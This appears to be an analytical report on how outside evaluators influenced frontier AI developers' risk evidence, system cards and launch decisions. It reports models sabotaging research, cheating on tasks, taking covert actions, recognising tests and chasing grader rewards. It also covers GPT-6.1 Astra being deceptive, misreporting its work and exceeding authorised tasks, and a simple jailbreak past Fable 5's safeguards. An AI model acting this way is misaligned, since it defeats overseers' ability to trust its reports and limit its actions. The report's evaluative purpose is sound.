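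AISI tried to solve the problem by making its tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, alongside Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. A second AI model played the user and supplied the results of the first model's actions. If the model under test refused or grew suspicious, the second model could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

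To check how realistic the simulation was, the researchers took logs of AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and simulated similar tasks. They showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. The best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did, which is harder to fix because a request to retrain an AI model's values is unusual wherever it appears.

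AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but all those that the researchers checked were false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused openly to help, for example with research meant to reduce a model's autonomy, but an open refusal doesn't corrupt the research. AISI doesn't report any change to Opus 4.5 as a result of the tests, and since the tests found no sabotage, they gave Anthropic little reason to make one.

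A count of zero can miss rare sabotage. In a different test, Anthropic caught Opus 4.1 sabotaging its work 0.8% of the time. A model that did this at random at that rate would show no sabotage in 100 independent tasks about 45% of the time. Testers would need roughly 370 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Souly and colleagues also raise the worse possibility that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident of not being caught.

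Their figures on test recognition should be read with caution for the same reason. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. But when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling sabotage tests from real use, so its lower rates don't show that it was less able to recognise tests. AISI saw the same pattern in Opus 4.6.

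Apollo Research and OpenAI also studied a training method for reducing covert actions, though this was research rather than a repair to a model awaiting release. They first measured covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a task required, in models including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, according to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*. They then studied deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Apollo Research reported that the method significantly reduced covert actions but did not eliminate them, and that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicated the result.

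In July 2026, Apollo Research reported that visible misbehaviour was falling in frontier models, but that the reinforcement learning developers use in production made models more inclined to seek whatever they believed their grader would reward. Better scores after retraining could come from that inclination rather than from honesty. The same month, Apollo called for outsiders to assess training runs as a standard part of AI safety. An outside assessor with access to Claude Opus 4's training run might have noticed the missing dataset before anyone tested the snapshot.

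## Risk evidence and system cards revised after outside review

Outside reviewers can also change what a developer measures, concludes or publishes about a model while the model stays the same. These changes matter because a developer relies on its own evidence to decide whether to release a model and how strongly to protect it, and a weak experiment can make a dangerous model look safe.

Outside reviewers spend most of their time reading and may never use the model themselves. The developer shows them a draft of its method or argument, and they ask for missing data and point out weaknesses.

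### How OpenAI estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, after postponing the launch. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain on their own computers. OpenAI can't ban users of these models, add a classifier or withdraw the models. An attacker can also train away the refusals, so testing whether the released version refuses harmful requests reveals little about the danger.

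*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff simulated an attacker with technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They first rewarded gpt-oss-120b for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version to do well at biology with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They called this process malicious fine-tuning. They compared the results with those of human experts, other open-weight models and o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability threshold.

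The result depends on how well OpenAI simulated the attack. If OpenAI had trained the model badly or picked the wrong tests, a real attacker might be able to do much more with the model than OpenAI found. OpenAI therefore asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method before the release. They received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with the paper's authors.

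According to METR (2025), OpenAI asked only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, improved the search for dangerous capabilities or added evaluations, and were feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

### What OpenAI adopted and declined

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. An appendix describes the adopted recommendations and gives reasons for declining the three remaining urgent ones. It doesn't list the other eight that OpenAI declined.

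METR made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. A model's rating could depend on this test, which METR considered especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

| METR's urgent request | OpenAI's response | METR's verdict |
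|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and reran all models | Implemented |
| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Used o3 to insert errors into laboratory procedures, then trained gpt-oss to find them | Implemented |
| Show how scores change with more computing during the test | Published plots | Implemented |
| State the assumed attacker's skills and resources | Described them in the paper | Implemented |
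| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for a "High" rating | Explained its use of ProtocolQA but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

OpenAI and METR disagree about whether OpenAI met the request for criteria. OpenAI includes it among the recommendations it implemented, but METR didn't count it because OpenAI had said only that it reached its ratings through a holistic process. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. This probably explains why OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

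The totals also appear inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers made only five recommendations but marked six as urgent. This could happen if another reviewer marked as urgent a point that METR had also raised but ranked lower, and OpenAI counted the point once. Neither METR nor OpenAI explains the discrepancy.

OpenAI declined to apply "best-of-N" methods, in which a model makes several attempts and keeps the best, to every evaluation. It had tried them in some tests and expected little benefit from using them in more. The published results support that decision for hacking, where none of the additional methods Wallace and colleagues tried raised scores by more than four percentage points.

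OpenAI also declined to compare refusals by open and closed models, a comparison meant to estimate how much an open model could help where a closed one refused. It replied that closed models had rarely refused the harmless questions used in most of its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about malicious tasks.

The remaining urgent recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it imperfectly represents real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it gave a safety signal that no other test provided. The argument is sound, but keeping a test that models fail also makes it easier to rate them below "High". OpenAI reduced this concern after the review by adding TroubleshootingBench, built from 52 laboratory procedures that experts had used and that were not available online. Every model tested, including o3, scored below 36.4%, the score needed to rank in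 the top fifth of experts.

### What the review changed

Even with the additional training data, gpt-oss scored below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA. The version trained for biology scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. The version trained for hacking couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss remained below "High" even after malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI released the model.

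The review therefore improved the evidence without changing the reported conclusion. Outsiders can't tell how much it changed the scores, because OpenAI published no results from before the review. When discussing the missing criteria, METR originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so and noted that its own conclusions had not changed.

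It is also uncertain whether outside review led OpenAI to add data on faulty laboratory procedures. In the model card, OpenAI presents the addition as a response to reviewers. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues explain that initial experiments had shown the model to be furthest behind experts in this area. Both accounts may be true, since the reviewers saw preliminary results, but OpenAI might have added the data without their input.

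SecureBio also tested gpt-oss itself. On average across four benchmarks, the maliciously fine-tuned versions scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, the most capable open-weight model available when SecureBio began. This raised the possibility that gpt-oss would give attackers more biological help than the models they could already download.

Two more open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while the work was under way. OpenAI tested them against gpt-oss, found them competitive with it, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss wouldn't significantly advance what open models could do in biology. SecureBio had finished its benchmarks before the new models appeared, so it didn't test them. OpenAI's conclusion may well be right, especially since it hadn't fine-tuned its rivals' models for harm and so probably underestimated their capabilities. But the conclusion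 depends on OpenAI's own follow-up tests and is more reassuring than SecureBio's comparison alone would have supported.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic has given METR a similar role in reviewing its risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of these models contributing to a catastrophe through their own sabotage was "very low but not negligible". The review appeared in October 2025, months after both models were released, so it could not have affected their launch.

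Anthropic sent METR its draft report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains which objections METR dropped as a result.

| METR's objections | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
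| Significant | 8 | 6 |
| Minor | 15 | 9 |

METR dropped two significant objections. The first was that Anthropic's argument about where dangerous goals might come from relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training could produce such goals too. The second was that Anthropic should state what abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a form that tests could prove wrong.

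METR's list of dropped objections doesn't include Anthropic's new wording, so readers can't always tell how Anthropic addressed them. Several of the minor objections were to single sentences whose reasoning Anthropic had not spelled out, and Anthropic could have answered these by adding the reasoning or deleting the sentence. When METR (2026) published its reviews, it still expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March draft.

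The revision did not resolve the main dispute. METR doubted that Anthropic's tests would catch a model with bad goals if the model could tell it was being tested. The same problem had stopped Apollo Research from reaching a conclusion about Opus 4.6. METR had also seen misconduct that Anthropic's tests had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did. It warned that the comparison was rough because it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models.

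METR also wanted Anthropic to state that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. After the revision, METR still had this objection and still advised monitoring close to 100% of Claude Code use, up from 10%.

Anthropic privately told METR about one problem with the SHADE-Arena results in its report. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic said that the experiments had methodological issues and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. The error made the model look more dangerous than it was, but METR still became slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. The March review still includes the objection and does not mention a correction to the report.

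METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in both versions of its review. However, it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that would not have existed before release.

### The survey with a missing answer

METR's next review exposed a factual error. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The argument relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

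Five employees had at first given a more worrying answer, with three thinking it likely and two thinking it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had meant a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the published claim inaccurate. An accurate version would report 15 employees who put the chance below 50% and one who had not directly answered.

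This is the clearest documented case of an outside review finding an error in a developer's risk evidence. Anthropic already had the survey answers, but the misstatement became public through METR. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR withdraws the objection on the assumption that Anthropic will correct the sentence. The review does not document a published correction.

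The survey's answer options were a larger weakness than the incorrect count. The lowest estimate employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results towards lower risk. Based on the summaries it received, METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on those employees.

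METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence for this was inadequate. METR relied instead on its own evaluations and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

| Question | gpt-oss method | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Opus 4.6 staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found before release? | Yes | No | No |
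| Change reported? | Yes, for 11 of 22 recommendations | Yes, in a revised draft | METR expected one |
| Tied to the finding? | Yes, by OpenAI and METR | Yes, by METR | Yes, by METR |
| Fix rechecked? | By METR, in the published paper | By METR, in the revised draft | METR assessed the expected change |
| Reviewer confirms it? | For 8 of METR's 17 recommendations | For 2 of 8 significant objections | Not the published correction |
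| Developer already knew? | Partly, about faulty laboratory procedures | Not stated | Yes, it had the answers |

### Changes to a system card

A developer can revise a system card by adding a tester's findings before launch, correcting an error afterwards, or changing its conclusion about the model's risk. Adding findings is the most common and requires the least of the developer. For example, Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI summarised SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss.

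Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and later corrected it. The original had no change log, but a later version has one with two entries. On 16 July, Anthropic added a footnote and fixed minor formatting errors. On 2 September, it replaced incorrect results for Claude Code Impossible Tasks, a test of whether a model cheats when it can't solve a programming task honestly.

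The incorrect results had been in the card for more than three months. Anthropic had published the correct ones four weeks earlier, in its addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, which suggests that its staff found the mistake while preparing the newer model's results. In the log, Anthropic credits no outside tester with either set of changes and gives no sign that an outsider reported the error, though one could have. Anthropic gave the same reasons for its choice of safeguards in both versions.

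OpenAI's gpt-oss system card exists in two versions, and the passage where they differ has no note saying so. In the web version, OpenAI explains that it used jailbreak prompts to get past refusals by Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 on a set of biology questions. The PDF omits this explanation, so its readers could reasonably wonder whether refusals had lowered the rival models' scores in the comparison with gpt-oss.

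### Outside results and capability thresholds

There is no documented case of an outside result alone moving a model across a capability threshold. The closest is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards and security measures than it had used for earlier models. Several outside red teamers had told the company that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before.

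The outside red teamers' reports probably contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4, but Anthropic also cited the model's stronger performance on virus acquisition tasks and its better use of tools. Anthropic never determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could not rule that out, and it doesn't say whether it would have decided differently without the red teamers.

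Anthropic has since raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for 11 months. METR had challenged Anthropic's evidence on misalignment that spring, which may have influenced the first change, though there is no documented link. The commentator thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

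Outsiders will struggle to show that a result crosses a threshold if developers don't share the exact criteria. Reviewers of gpt-oss could tell OpenAI that a test was weak, but they could not determine what score would have changed the model's rating. METR proposes, as a compromise, that developers share concrete thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests that depend on them.

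## Launches delayed, restricted or withheld

Developers lose far more by holding back a launch than by patching a classifier or correcting a risk report, so regular delays caused by outside testers would be good evidence of the testers' influence. But companies that explain a delay often mention "safety testing" without saying who did it, and they usually mean their own.

People use "delay" to describe quite different decisions. A developer can release the same product to everyone at a later date, or give the model only to a limited group, such as companies that defend computer networks. It can also withdraw a model that the public is already using, or decide not to release a model at all.

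A developer has internal grounds for delaying, restricting or withholding a launch if it acts on its own staff's findings, and external grounds if it acts on what outsiders found or demanded. External grounds don't always involve a tester, because a government can demand a delay without testing the model.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July 2026, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Pausing training may delay a future launch, but it doesn't determine what happens to a finished model.

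### Two early delays

In June 2024, OpenAI postponed GPT-4o's voice mode by about a month. OpenAI said it wanted to make the model better at refusing some content and needed to prepare its servers for millions of users. The outside red teaming was nearly over by then, so the testers' reports may have influenced the decision, but outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was for safety and how much was for server preparation.

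In July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of the gpt-oss models to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. The extra weeks may have helped OpenAI act on recommendations from METR and the other reviewers, but that would not mean their review caused the delay.

### Claude Mythos Preview, for cyber defenders only

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but the public couldn't use one until June. In the meantime, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

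Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later explained that the company had waited for stronger safeguards against hacking and so had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was replying to a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI, and the delay was one of nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He therefore had a reason to present the delay as a sacrifice.

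According to Amodei, Anthropic itself judged that the safeguards weren't ready. AISI also tested Mythos Preview and published its results, but he doesn't rely on them in his explanation.

*AI 162 Visions of Mythos* suggests that cost was also blocking a general release. The commentary reports that Anthropic had described the model as very expensive to serve and was trying to make it much more efficient first.

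Safety concerns explain the restriction better than cost alone. A company short only of computing power could have sold access to anyone at a high price, and would have had no reason to favour customers who defend networks. Anthropic's next steps also fit the safety explanation. It doubled its cyber safeguards staff in the month before the June launch, then released Claude Fable 5 with deliberately broad classifiers that blocked many harmless requests.

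But Anthropic also rationed Fable 5. When it restored the model in July, most subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on it, and after a week they had to pay extra for it. Computing power was probably still scarce, so both reasons may have played a part. If Anthropic couldn't have served a Mythos model to everyone in the spring, it gave up less by holding the model back than Amodei implied.

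### Claude Fable 5, withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

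According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Anthropic considered the finding minor. When it tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration. In its first statement, which Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026) quotes, the company objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

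Anthropic had an interest in playing the finding down, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, says she was the only outside expert to read the Amazon paper. She disputed that it showed a jailbreak, because the prompt was simply "Fix this code" (Lyons, 2026, *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*). To repair unsafe code, a model has to work out what is wrong with it, which is also what an attacker wants to know. A safeguard that blocks the attacker will therefore also hinder ordinary programmers.

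The government's explanation was broader than the Amazon report. In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026). The government published no order specific to the models and has not disclosed how much evidence it required.

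Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the Amazon report as prompting the order. Anthropic says only that the order came after the government learned of the report. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the report was about Fable 5's safeguards, and Lutnick's concern about foreign militaries would have applied even without a jailbreak. The report therefore probably triggered the order but was not the whole reason for it. This would also fit Transformer's account of a contest among presidential advisers in which CAISI played a marginal part.

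Anthropic responded by training a new classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time, and that Opus 4.8 now handles the blocked requests. It also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its opinion weakens the case for having withdrawn the model.

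Readers have only Anthropic's paraphrase of that opinion. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and that the centre was still not publishing its research in November. According to the article, officials at the centre had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, so it is harder to rely on the centre for independent confirmation.

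Anthropic warned that the repair, a new classifier, would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. BridgeMind, a benchmarking group, reported that Fable 5's score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 on debugging and from 73.6 to 38.4 on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). It blamed the classifier for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* noted that nobody had verified these results. Such a large fall is surprising if Opus 4.8 answered the redirected requests, so BridgeMind may have counted them as failures. Even so, Anthropic's warning implied some loss of usefulness.

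The dispute also led Anthropic to propose a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone can find out about it.

Such a scale won't settle every argument, as the Amazon finding shows. On Anthropic's evidence, the finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. But if Moussouris described the prompt correctly, it would score high on the last criterion, because programmers routinely type those three words. Someone would still have to decide which criterion mattered more and whether the total score justified taking a model offline.

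### GPT-5.6, held for the government

Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of vetted partners. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that OpenAI did this at the US government's request and shared the partners' details with the authorities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the Trump administration reviewed it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called it the first US frontier model cleared for release in this way.

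OpenAI didn't present the restriction as its own safety decision. The company said this kind of government access shouldn't become normal practice, because it kept useful tools from developers, businesses and security professionals. Altman supported extensive safety testing but complained about "the government picking the customers".

The request followed concerns at two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. The administration wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model, and intended to approve customers case by case. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, attributes these details to The Information. They don't include a test result, and the officials seem to have wanted time to examine the model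 regardless of what they might find.

The executive order of 2 June created a voluntary procedure in which federal agencies would use classified benchmarks to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, as Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) explains. A developer that uses the full 30 days will release its model later even if the government finds nothing wrong.

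OpenAI's own rules didn't call for the delay either. The company had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the new models, below its Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but didn't build a complete working attack by itself, according to Telegraph India's *Sol searching*.

By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for Sol in every round of testing. These findings could have justified restricting the model, and American officials may have known about them, since the two governments' institutes work on the same models. But OpenAI gave the government's request as its reason for the delay, and press accounts of that request don't mention AISI. There is still no evidence that AISI's findings contributed to the delay.

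### GPT-6 Astra's hacking features and Meta's Muse

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for hacking. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. This restriction is narrower than the one on Mythos Preview, because ordinary customers can use the model for everything else.

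OpenAI assigned the rating itself, under its own framework. AISI and four private organisations had tested Astra or its safeguards, but no documented link connects their work to the restriction. AISI's results on its simulated company network broadly support the rating, but they don't show whether AISI's findings reached OpenAI in time to influence it, or whether the company would have chosen the same restriction without them.

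In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had attributed the delay of one of the company's Muse models to safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The example suited his argument because it showed a company restraining itself without any outside rule. His explanation did not cover who tested the model or what they found.

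### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before launch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

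GPT-6.1 wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs with less help and was less likely to stop before it had finished. But it was also more deceptive and did not always report accurately what it had done, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, relayed in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that in some cases it turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

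The improvement and the faults may have a common cause. OpenAI wanted a model that kept working when a task became difficult, and a model that has learned to push past obstacles may also try to get around a missing permission. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. If that is right, the company can't train the faults away without making the model less useful.

Other events at the time may also explain the decision. OpenAI had just paused training of its most advanced models after its agents broke rules on internet access. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, Florida's attorney general was suing the company, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

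Political pressure could well have made OpenAI more cautious, or more willing to publicize its caution. But it doesn't explain why the company would call its newest model deceptive just before its developer conference, when it could have blamed a technical problem or announced nothing. That makes the stated reason fairly believable. On the other hand, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so it already had a strong product to sell and could do without an update.

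Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report didn't identify them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* pointed out. Without the names of the tests or the scores, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far the model fell short of the standard.

News outlets variously reported that OpenAI had delayed, shelved, scrapped or cancelled the model. OpenAI planned to investigate the faults and hoped to reuse the underlying model in later versions of GPT-6. By December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Although OpenAI withheld one version, the effect for customers was closer to a delay of a couple of months.

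### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because "we found they were not yet at the standard" needed for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

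Anthropic moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Johnson's headline mistakenly applies this six-week delay to the release. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the pretraining delay. The pause in releases has no announced end date and will last until Anthropic is satisfied with its classifiers.

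Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes a good case for scepticism about Anthropic's announced delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will see the new one. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model. On 9 November the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days before its shares began trading, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days after that. By then, the products that would bring in that quarter's revenue were already on sale.

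The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, because a company can face legal consequences for misleading investors in a prospectus. But it supports only the training delay. The only public evidence for the pause in releases is Amodei's statement, and he didn't name the models or say when they would otherwise have come out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also noted that Anthropic had continued to update its best models in recent months. The pause could still be genuine if the classifiers were good enough for Fable 5.2 but not for a more capable model.

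Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but a major stock index was adding the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy. What investors thought of the delay therefore can't be inferred from the price.

Outsiders were better placed to influence this decision than most of the earlier ones. Anthropic had given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recommends that the law require embedded evaluators. One of the evaluators with this access may have noticed that the classifiers were weak. But METR's known finding from its review inside Anthropic was about how fast the company was improving its models, and Amodei credited no outsider when he wrote that "we" had found the problem.

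### Looking for a counterexample

None of these cases shows that an outside tester's pre-release finding caused a developer to delay, restrict or withhold a model. A convincing example would need a launch date set before the finding, a dated report from the testers, and a statement by the developer that it changed its plans because of that report. Apollo's advice against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 is the best-known recommendation against release, but Anthropic hasn't said it ever planned to release that version.

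Fable 5 provides the strongest evidence of any case here that an outside finding delayed a launch and changed the product, if its return on 1 July counts as a separate launch. Outsiders found a specific way past the model's safeguards, and the model went offline. Anthropic then built a classifier against that behaviour, and a second group of outsiders tested the result before the model returned.

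The Fable 5 recall still isn't an example of pre-deployment testing working as intended. The model was already public when the government acted, and Anthropic wouldn't have withdrawn it over the Amazon report alone, since it openly disagreed with the recall. The finding had its effect because officials with legal power acted on it. Anthropic doesn't say when Amazon's researchers ran their tests. Only three days passed between the launch and the order, so some of the work may have happened before the launch. If so, a better way of passing on findings might have delayed the first launch instead of interrupting it.

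Outside scrutiny delayed the launch of GPT-5.6 because the government wanted to examine the model first. Such a delay could be valuable even if no particular finding caused it, since it gives testers time they rarely get. But it is evidence of the government's power to make a company wait, and the company would have waited just as long for a careless review as for a thorough one.

Testers may have caused delays even though there is no clear example. Developers have a motive to describe such decisions as their own, because holding back a model voluntarily looks responsible, whereas doing so after outsiders find a serious flaw suggests that the company nearly released something dangerous. Testers who have signed confidentiality agreements can't easily correct the impression. Developers also usually report outside findings in a system card at launch, so if testers persuaded a company to abandon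 a model, there might never be a card that mentions them.

Outside testers examined several of these models, and most of the decisions to delay, restrict or withhold a launch followed some kind of testing, but this does not establish that outside testing led to those decisions. The "who tested" column in the table below includes everyone known to have examined the model or its safeguards, whether or not their work influenced the decision.

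| Model | Decision | Stated reason | Who tested | What is independently confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o voice mode, 2024 | Later date | Better refusals; server capacity | OpenAI and outside red teamers | The delay, but not the weight of each reason |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Later date | More safety tests | OpenAI and SecureBio; METR and others reviewed the method | METR confirms the review, but not that it caused the delay |
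| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited group | Cyber safeguards not ready | Anthropic and AISI | The limited access, but not the reason |
| Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawal after launch, then return | Government order, after a report by Amazon researchers | Anthropic, Amazon and CAISI | One outside expert's account of the report; no published assessment by CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited group for 13 days | Request from the US government | OpenAI and AISI, with a government review | Press reports of officials' concerns, but no finding behind the request |
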